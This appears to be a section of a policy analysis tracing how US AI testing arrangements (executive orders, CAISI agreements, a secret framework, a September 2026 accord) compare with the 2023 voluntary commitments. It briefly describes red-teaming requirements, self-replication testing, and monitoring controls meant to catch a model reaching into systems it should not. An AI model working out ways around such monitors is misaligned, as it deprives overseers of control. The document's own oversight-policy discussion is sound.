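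Anthropic could remove the text from its website without withdrawing from the agreement, and it denied that it had withdrawn. It told TechCrunch that it still stood by the voluntary commitments and would add a section showing where its work matched them. In September 2025, the revised study still presented Anthropic's page on its commitments as an example for other companies. This gives Anthropic only limited support, because the researchers had stopped gathering evidence at the end of 2024 and may have been describing the page as it was then.

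The companies' own clause could also have ended the pledge, if regulation had caught up with it. Congress does not appear to have passed a law covering the same issues, and OpenAI was still proposing one in June 2026. Two other laws cover part of the same ground:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. It applies to models offered in the EU, so it doesn't replace the pledge for a model released only in the United States.
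- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require them to use any.

A company could argue that these laws together cover "substantially the same issues", at least for the models it sells in both places. The argument is weakest for the red-teaming clause, because neither law plainly requires independent experts to test every major new model in scope, as the companies promised in 2023. Going by the text, that promise still stands. A signatory that stopped keeping it would face criticism from groups like The Midas Project, but no official is responsible for asking it to explain.

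## Do later government testing agreements follow the 2023 pledge?

Later American testing arrangements follow the pledge in part. They cover most of the dangers it named and, with one exception, still rely on the companies' consent. In 2024 the US government stated that its testing agreements built on the 2023 commitments. But government staff now do some of the testing that the pledge left to experts chosen by the companies, often on models with the safeguards reduced or removed. None of these arrangements gives a tester the power to stop a release.

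### The October 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, just over three months after the first companies signed the pledge, President Biden signed an executive order that made part of it a legal duty. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, as saying that the White House recognised in 2023 that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that Biden followed up with the order for that reason.

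The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports. The duty fell on any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, large general-purpose models with possible military or criminal uses. Companies had to report:

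- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red teaming, and what the company had done about them.

NIST, the government's standards institute, was to write guidance on red teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming results they had on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

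Those are four of the pledge's five areas, in the same order and partly in the same words, so the drafters very probably worked from the pledge. They left out the fifth, harms to society such as bias, and narrowed the first to biology. They kept self-replication, the subject of the ARC test described in GPT-4's system card, and it became part of a federal reporting requirement less than eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

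The order also had a clearer scope than the pledge. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data such as gene sequences. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but nobody can check in advance whether a model will be "overall more powerful" than its rivals. However, computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a model just under the threshold might be more dangerous than one just over it.

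The order gave the government reports from companies, not access to their models. Companies had to report red-team results, but the text didn't clearly require them to do any red teaming or to use outside testers. The reporting section also gave officials no power to block a release, even if the results were alarming. The order applied earlier in a model's development than the pledge did, because it covered planned training. OpenAI had called this kind of government insight important in February 2023, but a report to an official is much weaker than an independent review.

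It lasted less than fifteen months before the Trump administration revoked it on its first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

### Agreements with the US institute

The US AI Safety Institute, set up inside NIST following Biden's order, signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set out how the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

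NIST wrote that evaluations under the agreements would build on the executive order and on AI developers' voluntary commitments to the administration. This documents the pledge's influence on the agreements, whereas the evidence on GPT-4 and the pledge doesn't document that one influenced the other.

The memoranda provided for access "prior to" release, which settled when testing should start, a point the red-teaming clause had left open. They also settled who counts as independent, at least for this testing, because the testers worked for the government and the companies didn't choose them. But NIST didn't define a major model, and its announcement gave no minimum testing period. The institute would offer feedback on possible safety improvements, which the companies could accept or reject. Within four months, the institute had published two joint evaluations with its British counterpart.

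Revoking the order did not end these agreements, because they were based on the companies' signatures. The new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the terms to match its priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had never signed the White House pledge.

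By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems. The companies had promised nothing like this in 2023, so the access went well beyond the pledge. NIST is counting its own work, and "frequently" leaves room for exceptions.

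The purpose had narrowed at the same time. The 2024 agreements concerned safety risks and ways to reduce them. The 2026 announcement focuses on national security, and NIST added that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that hands over an unreleased model is also helping the government gauge the US lead over foreign rivals. Bias and discrimination, which the pledge covered, don't appear in the announcement.

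### The June 2026 executive order

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that put a different agency in charge of the most sensitive decision. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". Gary Marcus had recommended much the same to the Senate in 2023. Both the draft and the final order ruled out that kind of oversight.

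The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the procedure that officials had 60 days to design:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cyber defence, leads the choice of a threshold for AI models' hacking ability, based on a classified set of tests. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
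2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

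The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Press reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. A model that still has to go through trusted users is likely to change again before it goes on sale, so officials could examine it early and never see the final version, as happened to ARC.

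The order covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that gave excellent help with a nerve agent but wrote mediocre attack code would fall outside the order, even though the pledge's first area would cover it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

CAISI announced its pre-deployment agreements a month before Trump's order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The NSA's role was new. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. In June, Trump gave the decision on coverage to the head of the NSA, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only had to be consulted on the design.

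The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in the same month the government subjected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, and worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Forlini gives the episode only one sentence, so it's unclear what evidence the government relied on. If the account is right, American officials had more power over release than any of the testing arrangements gave them, and they used it without a published standard.

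### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later an official told Axios that the framework was complete, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies attended a meeting to go through the framework. Forlini couldn't establish whether the text they discussed was final.

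The White House had no plans to publish its framework for testing AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a decent argument for keeping a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it would tell attackers what the government worries about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and, as Axios pointed out, not the framework. Publishing how many days officials get with a model, who may see the results and what follows from a bad one would not teach anyone how to carry out an attack. Outsiders would need those terms to compare the framework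 with the 2023 pledge, which the White House published in full on the day of the signing.

Secrecy also favours the companies included in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and modify. A small developer can't easily plan for rules it hasn't read. Victor Menaldo's complaint that established companies can "game" voluntary agreements fits this framework better than the pledge, which any newcomer could at least read.

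### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Trump announced the next agreement publicly. After a lunch at the White House, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document on frontier AI. Five of the six companies had signed the 2023 commitments, four of them in July and Nvidia in September. Amazon and Microsoft, which had also signed in July 2023, did not sign the new document.

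Sanger wrote that the accord closely echoed Biden's agreement and that many of the executives were already taking the steps it described. White House officials had conceded much the same about some companies in 2023. The published accounts don't show that the drafters worked from the pledge, so the link is the similarity between the two agreements, which involved mostly the same companies.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

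- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and any attempt by a model to get into systems it shouldn't;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't;
- an outside auditor that assesses the controls independently;
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the auditors' reports and sees that the company acts on them.

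The accord goes further than the pledge in two ways. Its controls apply during training, whereas the 2023 testing duties began with a public release. It also includes an external auditor, which the pledge did not have.

The accord's auditor examines the company's controls and need not examine the model. Suppose a company installs an alarm that sounds when one of its AI agents contacts more than a hundred unfamiliar computers in an hour. The auditor can confirm that the alarm sounds at a hundred and one, but needs a standard to judge whether the limit should have been five. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for the audit and doesn't identify the auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies.

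Avani Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) asks who audits the auditors. She heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from rules that required accreditation, but her question is still a good one. In company accounting, regulators register auditors and can discipline them. Under the accord, a developer can hire any firm it likes without a regulator's approval. GPT-4's testers had a similar relationship with OpenAI.

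Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The law firms' descriptions of the four layers do not include this commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately committed in September to bringing in embedded evaluators, and Sanger may have conflated the two.

### What the companies and the government have done since

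The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. The White House announced one on 3 December, after members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories that day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

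At the time of the announcement, the companies had promised to hire auditors and had four weeks left to do so. The deadlines improve on the pledge, which had none. They all fall within about four months of signing, whereas Wang and colleagues had recommended a progress report at six months. The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than checking whether controls work. CNA's report mentions no duty to name the auditors or publish their findings.

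The administration's other new body is still at the planning stage. Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and asked for a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due in early February 2027. The force first met in late October, and its task includes considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

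Meanwhile, the government's own testing center has weakened. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader. Its director served only days in April, and his replacement resigned within months.

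Two former officials also told the news agency anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the centre's silence seems more worrying than the reporting line, because outsiders can't check for interference if it doesn't publish its findings.

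The accord leaves CAISI's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has when the largest companies are also being urged to hire their own evaluators. A government tester can use classified knowledge of real attacks and compare several companies' unreleased models, which a hired auditor usually can't do. Those are good reasons to keep both kinds of testing. But the accord's four layers don't mention a government tester, and companies can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator.

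### Two binding rules

The European Union's AI Act is a law that binds developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, and its 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models. Exceptions include cases where a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or where the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The developer also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance.

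Signing the EU's code of practice is optional, and Meta declined. Companies that refuse must still comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Unlike the pledge, the code includes a rule for when to stop and an authority that can question developers. Developers still write the criteria and usually pick the evaluator.

Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A company can't withdraw from a state law as it could from the accord. But the first audits are more than a year away, and the White House may try to prevent them, since it has already issued an order against state regulation of AI.

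### Which of the 2023 gaps have closed

The table shows where each later instrument changed the seven points the pledge left open, such as the testers' independence and who checks on the companies.

| Instrument | Gaps closed or narrowed | Main gaps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Who checks: the government received red-team results | No outside testers, access to models or stopping rule; revoked in January 2025 |
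| US institute agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Independence: government staff test. Access: models before release, often with fewer safeguards | No announced minimum time, right to see the final version or stopping rule; the centre has stopped publishing |
| Executive order of June 2026 and its framework | Independence: the NSA leads the decision on which models count. Time: up to 30 days | No minimum time; cyber only; framework unpublished; licensing ruled out |
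| White House accord, September 2026 | Who checks: an outside auditor and a board committee | No standard for the audit, definition of independence, penalty or stated result that stops a release |
| EU code of practice | Independence: outside evaluation, with exceptions. Stopping rule: set by the developer. Who checks: the European Commission | The developer sets the criteria and usually chooses the evaluator |
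| Independent audits in Illinois | Who checks: independent auditors, by law | No audits until 2028 |

The most persistent gap in the four federal instruments is that none guarantees that testers will see the version of the model released to the public. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI had already identified this as a condition of a reliable judgement.

### The argument over voluntary arrangements

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to their results. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, said the accord was "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. The accord came together within weeks of the calls that month to slow AI development. Illinois, by contrast, will not begin its audits until 2028.

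The stronger evidence is the access companies gave. The government received reports under the one compulsory American instrument, while the voluntary agreements gave it access to unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards removed. A company may well share more when it can negotiate confidentiality and walk away than when its lawyers are working out the minimum a statute requires. This is an inference, since no American law has tried to compel this kind of access. There is also contrary evidence from Britain, where Anthropic released models in 2024 and 2026 without first giving the government's testers access.

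Critics reply, correctly, that a company or a president can take back whatever they grant. Biden's binding order disappeared in a day because Congress had not passed it as a law, so it had legal force only as long as a president wanted it. Yet the non-binding memoranda survived the change of administration, because the new administration also wanted the models and rewrote the terms to suit itself. Buchanan argues that the federal government "will need to act once again", and a statute would at least take another vote in Congress to undo.

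Secrecy is the more serious objection. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies on the 2023 pledge because the White House had published its text and the companies had published some information about their testing. Outsiders could not score companies on the August framework in this way. If a company declined to take part, or gave officials only brief access to a model, the public might never find out.

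Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the arrangements are. Ropes & Gray described the June order as "voluntary in form" but stressed how large an apparatus the government was building behind it. A company that saw export controls take Anthropic's models off the market might hesitate to refuse a request for access. That pressure could make testing more thorough, but it could also let officials favour one company over another, with no published standard that the disfavoured company could appeal to.

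Some of this would be easy to fix without a new law. The White House could publish the parts of the framework that the order doesn't classify, and CAISI could resume publishing its evaluations. Neither step would require companies to share more than they already do.
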